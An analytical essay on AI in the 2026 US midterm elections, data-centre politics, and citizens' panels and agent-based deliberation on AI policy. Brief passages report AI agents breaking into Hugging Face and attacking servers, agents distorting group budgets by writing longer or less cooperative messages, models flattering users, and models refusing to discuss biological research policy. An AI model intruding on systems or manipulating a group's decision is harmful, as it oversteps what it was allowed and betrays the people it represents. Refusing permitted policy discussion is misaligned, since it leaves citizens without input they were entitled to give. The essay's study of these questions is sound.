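Neither network had much reason to talk about AI. Leading the Future knew from polls that the public distrusted the industry, so praising AI might have lost its candidates votes. The funding group had a more popular cause, but warnings of extinction had ranked last when campaigners tested messages, and a safety law is hard to explain in thirty seconds. Any advertisement that wins votes can also make the winner grateful and get other politicians to notice, so a super PAC doesn't need to persuade anyone about AI.

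This method does badly on the test of reason-giving, because voters heard arguments for a candidate that were unrelated to the funders' reasons for paying for them. The two networks' results also provide almost no evidence of how voters respond to frames about AI, since their advertisements seldom contained one. Curi reports that Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that favours regulation, instead ran advertisements in four states about candidates' positions on AI.

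### The Bores primary

One contest did centre on AI regulation. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. In November 2025, Leading the Future made him its first target. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had backfired by helping a candidate who had been nowhere near the lead in a crowded field.

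By the June primary, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and the funding group Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, and Leading the Future could present it as a warning to other legislators. Neither account fits the spending well, since his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents did. Voters did not reject AI regulation either, because the winner also favoured it. Whether or not the advertisements worked, the prospect of $8 million of hostile advertising might still deter a state legislator in Ohio or Virginia from sponsoring a safety law.

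Despite the victory, the super PAC lost financial support. Bloomberg reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly, and that Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### "Data Center Darline"

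Leading the Future and its allies spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, than on any other competitive general election. Two super PACs, American Mission and Building the Future, spent a combined $4.8 million to help the Republican senator, Darline Graham. Some reports give lower figures because they leave out part of this spending. Graham received 46.5% of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat.

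Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". Her advertisements portrayed Graham as a puppet of the president who cared more about his data centre than about voters' living costs, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Carson, of the funding group Public First, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe a broader technology programme, including protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, and they attribute much of the Democrats' success in places like South Carolina to national headwinds against Republicans. Democrats also won in Texas, where Musk had spent about $224 million on the Republicans. A swing large enough to flip both states could have beaten Graham even without the attacks over data centres.

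### How data centres became the AI issue

Data centres gave campaigns something physical to show in their advertisements. AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, counted $311 million spent on advertisements mentioning AI data centres, in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats spent $234 million and Republicans $71 million. The campaign group Climate Power published these figures, and NJTODAY.NEWS reported them in *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Newsweek gives a smaller figure, $140 million, for advertising against data centres by Democratic campaigns and their allies. Both figures can be correct, because an advertisement can mention data centres among other grievances without being mainly about them.

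Sherrod Brown's Senate race in Ohio shows how the frame worked. A campaign advertisement said that one of the world's largest data centres was going up in Wood County, and that his opponent, Jon Husted, had given away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. This message has all four elements of a frame in Entman's terms: the problem is higher bills, the cause is a tax break, the culprit is a named politician, and the remedy is to vote him out and make the companies pay. Warnings about superintelligence rarely include all four, and a county can do little about superintelligence. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, said the whole election was about "costs and corruption", and data centres fit both complaints.

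The frame also included fears about work. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres stood for voters' anxiety about losing their livelihoods as well as for local energy prices. In Michigan, the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability. His programme also included a ban on superintelligence.

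People's own reasons for opposing data centres were more varied than the campaign messages, which focused mainly on electricity bills. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed a data centre in their community. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. Concern about water was more typical than concern about bills, and one respondent thought that draining the region's reserves would be "catastrophic", a very different sense of the word from the one used in debates about AI safety.

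### Forty-one local votes

Voters in 41 places could decide directly on data center measures. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports a tally by Ballotpedia and CNBC of local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters supported restrictions in every case except Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review of industrial projects. The measures included bans, moratoriums, limits on energy use, rules requiring voter approval before construction, and advisory votes.

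Other counts differ slightly. Late on election night, the tracker Data Centers on the Ballot listed 33 restrictions as passed or ahead, with about a dozen uncounted. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that the industry won two contests, and Bloomberg reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. Trackers can use different definitions of a data centre measure, and some did not yet have full results.

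The 41 places where 40 out of 41 results went the same way were not a representative sample of the country, since a measure reaches the ballot where residents have organised, often because a company wants to build nearby. The exit polls are a better guide to opinion elsewhere. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities opposed a local data centre nationally and in every Senate battleground, and most Republicans were also opposed but still voted for Republican candidates.

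### What the exit polls measured

News organisations disagree about the subject of a question in the NBC News exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin write that it was data centres, Reason says "AI data centers", and Free Press Journal, citing the news service Stateline, says "AI and data centers". In the poll, 23% of voters said the subject was "crucial" in their vote for Congress and 33% called it a "major" factor, which add up to the widely reported 56%.

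Neither wording can isolate concern about catastrophe. A pensioner whose electricity bill has gone up, a paralegal who expects software to take her job, and a programmer who thinks that AI may kill everyone could all answer "major", and the poll would record them as the same. A construction worker who voted Republican because he wants the data centre built could also answer "major", since a factor can move a vote in either direction. Under the narrower wording, which asks only about data centres, the programmer might even say that they were not a factor.

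The form of the question also raises the figure, because people asked whether a named issue mattered can say yes to that one and to every other. The result is quite different when they have to choose one. In an NBC poll in October, 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) describes a similar question in the exit poll, which offered six issues. The economy was chosen by 39%, the state of democracy by 33%, immigration by 14%, health care by 8%, foreign policy by 4% and crime by 3%. AI was not among the options, so the answers can't show where it would have ranked.

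Reason argues that the 3% understates the importance of data centres because anger about them adds to anger about prices, which ranked first. That is plausible, but it would make data centres harder to separate from the cost of living as an issue, and even harder to connect with the risk of human extinction.

NBC found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it. The question was about AI itself, not data centres, and the harm could be anything from deepfakes to human extinction. CBS found that people who expected more harm than good were also more likely to oppose a local data centre. This makes it reasonable to read opposition to data centres as partly a judgement on AI, though it doesn't show which dangers people had in mind. NBC ran its exit poll jointly with other news organisations, so the CBS results may not be independent confirmation.

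A better exit poll would have asked separately about electricity, jobs and loss of control over AI, and put each question to a different random third of voters so that one answer did not affect the next.

### Extinction on the campaign trail

Some voters raised the risk of extinction unprompted. A former congressman who was running again in Southside Virginia wrote in The New Republic that he had planned to talk about groceries, rent and health care for the first few months, and not about AI. But in his first week, voters asked about AI at every event. Most asked about children and chatbots, scams that target old people, or which skills schools should still teach, but he also heard more and more about existential risk. At a farmers' market, a 73-year-old watermelon grower complained about the cost of diesel and then asked, "But what about these rogue bots? Seems like they might just kill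 us all." At one town hall, a third of the questions were about AI, and over half were about either AI or data centres.

This is useful evidence that surveys seldom provide, because nobody had suggested the idea to the grower that day. But the candidate chose which stories to tell. He had been a visiting scholar at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and admits he had spent years looking for excuses to talk about AI, so he may remember these conversations better than others. People who go to town halls are also unusually interested in politics, and that summer's warnings had been hard to miss.

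He sides with neither camp in the argument over distraction. He writes that voters object to anyone building a machine that could end humanity for private profit, and he wanted Congress to treat the danger as an emergency. But he thinks people in the technology world have made a broad coalition harder to build by raising extinction "often to the exclusion of risks the rest of us know".

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia combined extinction risk with criticism of the rich in his victory speech: "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." He mentioned extinction, but mainly to criticize rich people who expect to escape what they are doing to everybody else. Bernie Sanders had made a similar connection in September. Catastrophic risk may therefore reach a mass audience as part of a complaint about wealth.

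### A general swing to the Democrats

A simpler account of the result is that AI mattered little. In the NBC exit poll, 63% of voters disapproved of Trump's performance and 44% said opposing him was one reason for their House vote. Drawing on its exit polls, CBS News (2026) describes a referendum on the president, with most voters critical of the economy, his tariffs and the decision to take military action against Iran. On this view, Democrats would have won without mentioning data centres, and supporters of every cause the party took up could afterwards claim a share of the victory.

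Several pieces of evidence are supposed to show that AI had an independent effect. The survey researchers found that, after controlling for party, ideology and demographics, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic. The controls make this better evidence than a raw comparison, but the cause could run the other way. Trump promoted data centres loudly, and in August he wrote that only communities that wanted to end up "backwards and poor" should refuse them. People who had come to dislike Trump might have turned against data centres because he liked them.

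Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87%) were AI "boosters". We can learn little from this without knowing the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also close to 87%, the losers were typical of their party.

Climate Power's memo cites a Hart Research poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points, whereas neither party had led in August. Campaigning may have caused the change, but it could also reflect a general drift towards Democrats in the same months. The poll's sponsor also wants politicians to believe the issue matters.

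The best contrary evidence is that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason, which reports this from an analysis on the social network X, suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats could no longer stand out. Texas fits this explanation. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but later announced that it would stop issuing permits. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only" and beat him. Candidates may also have used the issue more in difficult seats, which would make it look less effective than it was.

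Researchers could help settle whether data centres affected the vote by comparing the swing in counties where a company had proposed one with the swing in similar counties where none had. Until they do, the safest reading is that data centres probably helped Democrats somewhat and that catastrophic risk had no measurable effect. Aidan Yao, an investment strategist, told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but the exit polls do not support that view.

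### Deliberation, a mandate or neither

The campaign before a vote can come close to deliberation, though the vote alone is not deliberation. The debate over data centres did fairly well by that standard. Opponents made claims that voters could check, such as the size of a tax break, and people in 41 places could accept or reject a specific remedy. The debate over catastrophic risk did much worse. The subject hardly appeared in advertising by the two biggest AI funding networks, and few voters had to compare an audit with a licence or a moratorium on training.

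Election winners usually claim a mandate. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1990 that an election result alone cannot show that voters wanted the winner's policies, because they choose between people, not lists of proposals. This objection applies to the congressional results, but much less to the local measures. The new congressional majority is entitled to legislate on AI, as any majority is, but the results don't show which law voters wanted. They may still put some political pressure on Congress. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members to fear voters more than the industry's money.

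The winners' plans so far are varied and mostly modest. Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, will enter the House. Representative Greg Casar said the new majority should protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas. Nine newly elected Democratic governors have promised to make data centres use clean energy and cover their own costs, according to Climate Power. None of these proposals would limit how powerful a model a company may train. A federal law still needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

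The proposal most likely to slow AI down comes from Texas, where Hinojosa has vowed to establish a moratorium on new data centres. The state accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030. Companies may build elsewhere. If they can't, a dispute that voters heard about mainly as a matter of electricity and water will have slowed AI more than the warnings of extinction did, and the public will not have debated the pace of AI development in terms of that risk.

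## Citizens' panels and deliberative polls on AI

Voters in the 2026 midterms had little chance to compare policies on catastrophic AI risk. A mini-public gives a small group of citizens time to do so. Organisers usually choose the members by lot, have experts brief them and ask for a joint report. Such panels have discussed AI in several countries since 2023, though human extinction has rarely been their main subject.

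### From the lottery to the final report

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the assembly's members were chosen by lottery. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland whose addresses the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 said they could spare four days. The organisers drew 40 members from the 177, weighting the draw to make the group resemble the region's population in age, sex, education and politics.

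The weighting matters because people who volunteer for four days of discussion are unusual. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 44% had a degree, compared with 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. People who placed themselves furthest to the right made up 11% of respondents but only 7% of volunteers, and three of them joined the assembly. The weighting could not correct for the absence of the nine in ten people who never replied. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put some of them off, so the assembly probably had too few people who find AI confusing or boring.

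The members then hear expert witnesses and discuss the subject in small groups. Facilitators try to stop confident speakers from dominating, which partly answers Lynn Sanders's and Iris Marion Young's criticism of deliberation. The Swiss members agreed on rules such as balanced speaking time, chose which issues to pursue and drafted proposals. In Belgium, 60 people met over three weekends in early 2024. According to the Belgian EU presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), all the members commented on the final text, and the organisers either worked in their comments or added them at the end.

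A deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, ends with a questionnaire instead of a report. Participants answer the same questions before and after learning about and discussing a subject, so researchers can measure how much opinions change. The survey at Nate Soares's Harvard talk was also taken before and after, but a deliberative poll uses a representative sample and presents competing arguments. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that the result is hypothetical, because it describes what the public would think if it were better informed. Participants also have to choose among options that somebody else wrote.

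Citizens' panels and deliberative polls would be a good way to find out whether people still fear extinction from AI after discussing it, but nobody seems to have used them for that. The nearest equivalent was a 2023 forum on how chatbots should behave, which Meta held with Stanford University for more than 1,500 people in four countries.

### Who sets the question and picks the witnesses

Framing enters these exercises before the members meet. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes unusually openly how this happened in an early American exercise. The project, a nonprofit, recruited 1,000 people who matched the United States population in age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants chose between pairs of statements, each meant to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for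 the public".

That sentence presupposes that companies will build AI and that someone can make it safe. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants added the other 44. Moderators removed duplicates and nonsense, but also statements that the organisers could not act on, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI". The organisers wanted results that developers could turn into tests for their models, but this rule also meant that a ban could not win. Participants still had a large influence on the outcome, because they wrote the five most popular statements. The organisers' list had evidently missed some of what people cared about most.

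This exercise involved little deliberation. Nearly everyone voted alone on a screen, and only six people joined a discussion with OpenAI, which had agreed to consider the results and respond.

Belgium's foreign ministry, the FPS Foreign Affairs, sponsored and organised the Belgian panel and chose AI as its subject. It asked the members which direction the European Union should take. Two of the panel's nine key messages accordingly concern Europe's position in the world and its role in global agreements, and the members objected to AI monopolies partly because most of the companies are not European. A panel advising humanity as a whole might have cared less about where the companies are based.

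The choice of witnesses mattered more for the People's Panel on AI, which met around the time of the Bletchley summit. The Sortition Foundation selected its 11 members at random, and they spent four days talking to experts, trying out AI tools and attending the AI Fringe, according to an account published by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. The Fringe's own report describes it as a separate series of events intended to widen the discussion beyond the summit's focus on the most advanced models. The members therefore heard the Fringe's speakers in person and the summit's speakers on a livestream. Connected by Data, which convened the panel, also helped to edit the Fringe's report.

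A fair list of witnesses is hard to draw up. If organisers invite one researcher who fears extinction and one who doesn't, panel members may conclude that the field is evenly split. Inviting researchers in proportion to expert opinion would require a reliable survey of that opinion, and the existing surveys are disputed.

### Loss of control and everyday harms

The American exercise produced the clearest ranking. Its organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores. Oversight, public understanding and governance scored highest, above all 11 kinds of risk. Among those risks, "advanced AI", which covered systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came third, behind misuse and unreliable performance. It ranked above discrimination and the category that included lost jobs and inequality.

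The statement "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" was the third least popular of all. People may have feared a takeover and still thought nuclear-style rules excessive, or they may have disliked the statement because it didn't complete the sentence. The category averages should be read with some caution because they depend on how the organisers sorted the statements. Misuse included biological weapons, so part of the concern about catastrophe was counted there.

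In the Swiss survey, 63% were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. This ranked fourth of six problems, behind malicious use (81%), deepfakes and disinformation (77%) and loss of privacy (65%), and ahead of lost jobs (59%) and biased decisions (50%). The order changed when respondents could name only two priorities for Swiss policy. According to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 40% chose preventing uncontrolled AI, more than twice as many as chose preventing unemployment, although almost as many people worried about jobs. The option's full wording was "uncontrolled or dangerous AI", which could also have attracted people thinking of hackers.

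The 40 members of the Belgian assembly wrote 20 proposals under five headings: the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human and AI creations, and responsible practices. None of the headings is about losing control of AI, but in their opening message the members call for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously. They seem to have feared that people would hand over their choices to software and come to depend on it. They wanted people in every profession to keep enough knowledge to take over when a system fails. A member of the American discussion group similarly worried that governments and individuals would rely on ever better AI, which "will make us lose control over our life".

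This loss of control is closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which a society gradually weakens until it can no longer absorb a shock, than to Bostrom's paper-clip story, in which a machine overpowers its makers. Citizens may find the gradual version easier to believe because they can already see signs of it in themselves. One American participant, for example, said she was becoming dependent on ChatGPT.

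None of the Belgian panel's nine key messages was about catastrophe as such. The panel called deepfakes and unreliable information a serious risk to people and democracy. But the introduction to its report includes a poem in which one member, Jonny, compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom.

| Exercise | Members | Task | Place of catastrophic risk | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June 2023 | 1,000 voting online, six in a discussion | Rank statements about making AI safe | Third of 11 kinds of risk | OpenAI agreed that overreliance needs better tests |
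| Britain, autumn 2023 | 11, for four days | Compare what they learned with their hopes, and recommend how to involve the public | No ranking in the task | The panel advised a research project |
| Belgium, February–April 2024 | 60, for three weekends | Propose a direction for the European Union | No key message of its own | Politicians and companies received the report |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40, for four days | Choose issues and write proposals | No heading of its own, but a call to limit autonomous decisions | The organisers published 20 proposals |

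These results are weak evidence of what citizens think about the risk of extinction. A panel that didn't give the subject its own heading may have considered the danger and dismissed it, or may never have heard a witness argue that it was real. Comparing the Swiss survey with the Swiss proposals can't show whether people changed their minds, because 734 people answered the survey and 40 wrote the proposals. All four exercises took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Cremer and Kemp expect citizens who deliberate about a danger to become more concerned, and the results of the AI panels neither support nor contradict that expectation.

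### What sponsors did with the results

OpenAI responded politely but selectively to the American exercise. Participants had ranked "sufficient regulations" second of all 136 statements. The company agreed that overreliance on AI, the subject of the top statement, needed more thorough evaluation, but it mostly listed programmes it already had. Anthropic went further in a related project. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* reports that about a thousand Americans helped to write a "constitution", a set of principles for a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic trained a model on it. This was a concrete result, but the participants helped decide how an AI system should behave, not whether the company should build more powerful ones.

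Governments have done less. Press Club Brussels' *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* mentions that some gap remained between the Belgian panel's concerns and the AI Act. The panel could not have closed it, because negotiations on the Act were already over. According to Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, the panel produced a vision of desirable and undesirable AI instead of a list of recommendations, so it is difficult to check whether anyone acted on it. The members asked for follow-up and were surprised at how little interest the Belgian media took in them.

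The British panel set out to comment on an international summit. It later advised a research project on AI literacy and public participation, according to UKAIRS, which is a useful but modest outcome given its original aim.

### Software that deliberates for people

Citizens' assemblies are expensive and typically have between 50 and 200 members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could bring deliberation to many thousands of people. A language model could summarise and group participants' arguments, flag abuse, and prompt people to reflect before they post. Each additional participant would cost little, since computers would do work that now requires trained staff. Citizens would still argue and make the judgements themselves.

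Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a system in which a software agent interviews a person and then speaks for that person in a discussion with other agents. Another model drafts a policy and revises it after each round. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops such models.

The team first ran 1,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people, on how to govern swarms of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Every discussion ended in agreement at the earliest possible point. Real people disagree sharply about AI, so this is a reason to doubt the simulation. The team then switched to a harder task, dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for another.

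In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of deciding on such a budget. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10.

| Method | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The participant argues directly with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent represents the participant | 6.9 |
| One AI model interviews the participant and decides alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure matches one satisfaction questionnaire, but the same calculation gives about 58% for the direct comparison in the table and 40% for ratings during the discussion. Direct participation also meant talking to machines, so the experiment did not test how agents compare with a room full of people. When asked to imagine that comparison, participants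 were evenly split.

Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after arguing for themselves and 13.9 after an agent argued for them. Some of that change may come from answering twice. The study was about methods of discussion, so it does not show how people would rank the risk of extinction against discrimination or job losses.

### When the subject of the debate runs the debate

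A separate test with almost 6,000 simulated discussions showed how easily agents could distort a decision. An agent moved the group's budget closer to what the person it represented wanted when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when it spoke later. If participants learned this, each would have a reason to make their agent long-winded and stubborn, which would make the discussion worse for everyone. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on four rival models. Four in five of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

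The researchers had planned 6,000 discussions but lost 53, under 1%, because models refused to discuss biological research. The loss wasn't random, because companies train models to refuse such requests given the danger of biological weapons, one of the main catastrophic risks. A safety measure thus kept some agents from discussing a subject on which citizens might want to advise.

Models could also introduce bias without refusing anything, for instance by repeating the disputed 10% estimate of extinction risk that Kauk found in their answers. Enríquez and colleagues themselves warn that models favour Western values, flatter users and underrepresent minority views in summaries. In a debate about restricting AI companies, a model made by one of those companies might select the arguments for the summary.

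Defenders can fairly reply that human facilitators have biases too. Researchers can run a model on the same transcript a hundred times to look for bias, which they can't do with a person. Organisers could also publish the transcripts, have several companies' models write rival summaries and let participants correct them. But one popular model could make the same mistake in every panel in a country, while human facilitators' mistakes differ from one to the next.

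Revel and Pénigaud conclude that AI summaries of public opinion may guide a debate but should never bind anyone. They argue that a public has no single will for a machine to find, since the answer depends partly on the method. The fourth principle of Enríquez and colleagues, that AI should assist active citizens and not replace them, also counts against letting agents deliberate on people's behalf. Anthis and colleagues agree that agents should amplify human participation. They suggest using agents mainly where ordinary people can't take part directly, for instance because a discussion depends on a company's confidential information. But in that case, the people represented couldn't check what their agents had agreed to. The Swiss members deliberated without AI.

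### Small groups, sponsors and slow procedures

Even with a perfectly random sample, a vote among 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which is a serious objection to treating a panel as a poll. Defenders of panels value them for the reasons that members give and for agreement among people who differ. The Belgian panel adopted its report almost unanimously, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). But such agreement is less impressive when the text is vague, since hardly anyone would vote against AI that helps workers without replacing them.

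Running several panels at once would make up for the small size of each panel and show how much the sponsor's choices affect the result. Organisers could include the option of not building superintelligence in the question for only half the panels, or vary the order of the witnesses. If all the panels reached similar conclusions, the charge that sponsors determine the result would be much weaker.

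Critics also complain that panels have no power, though few supporters of democracy would want 60 unelected people to write a law on their own. Ireland found a workable compromise when it reconsidered its abortion law. In 2017, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution. A parliamentary committee then examined the proposal, and voters approved the change in a referendum the following year. No AI panel has had a comparable route to a decision. As a smaller step, a government could promise in advance to respond publicly to each recommendation and give its reasons.

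The last objection is that assemblies are too slow if catastrophe is near. An assembly would be the wrong way to work out why agents are attacking a company's servers. But *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it, where slow and careful thought is an advantage. An assembly that meets on weekends for three months is also quick compared with legislation, since California took two years to pass a law on catastrophic risk.

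The two jobs overlap, because whether an incident counts as an emergency depends partly on how much risk people accept. Citizens could settle some of that question beforehand by recommending which test results should make a company stop training a model. Engineers would then judge whether a model had produced such a result. A standing assembly could revise the rule as the technology changed, without recruiting a new panel each time, and the Edinburgh Futures Institute has published a proposal for one on AI in Britain.
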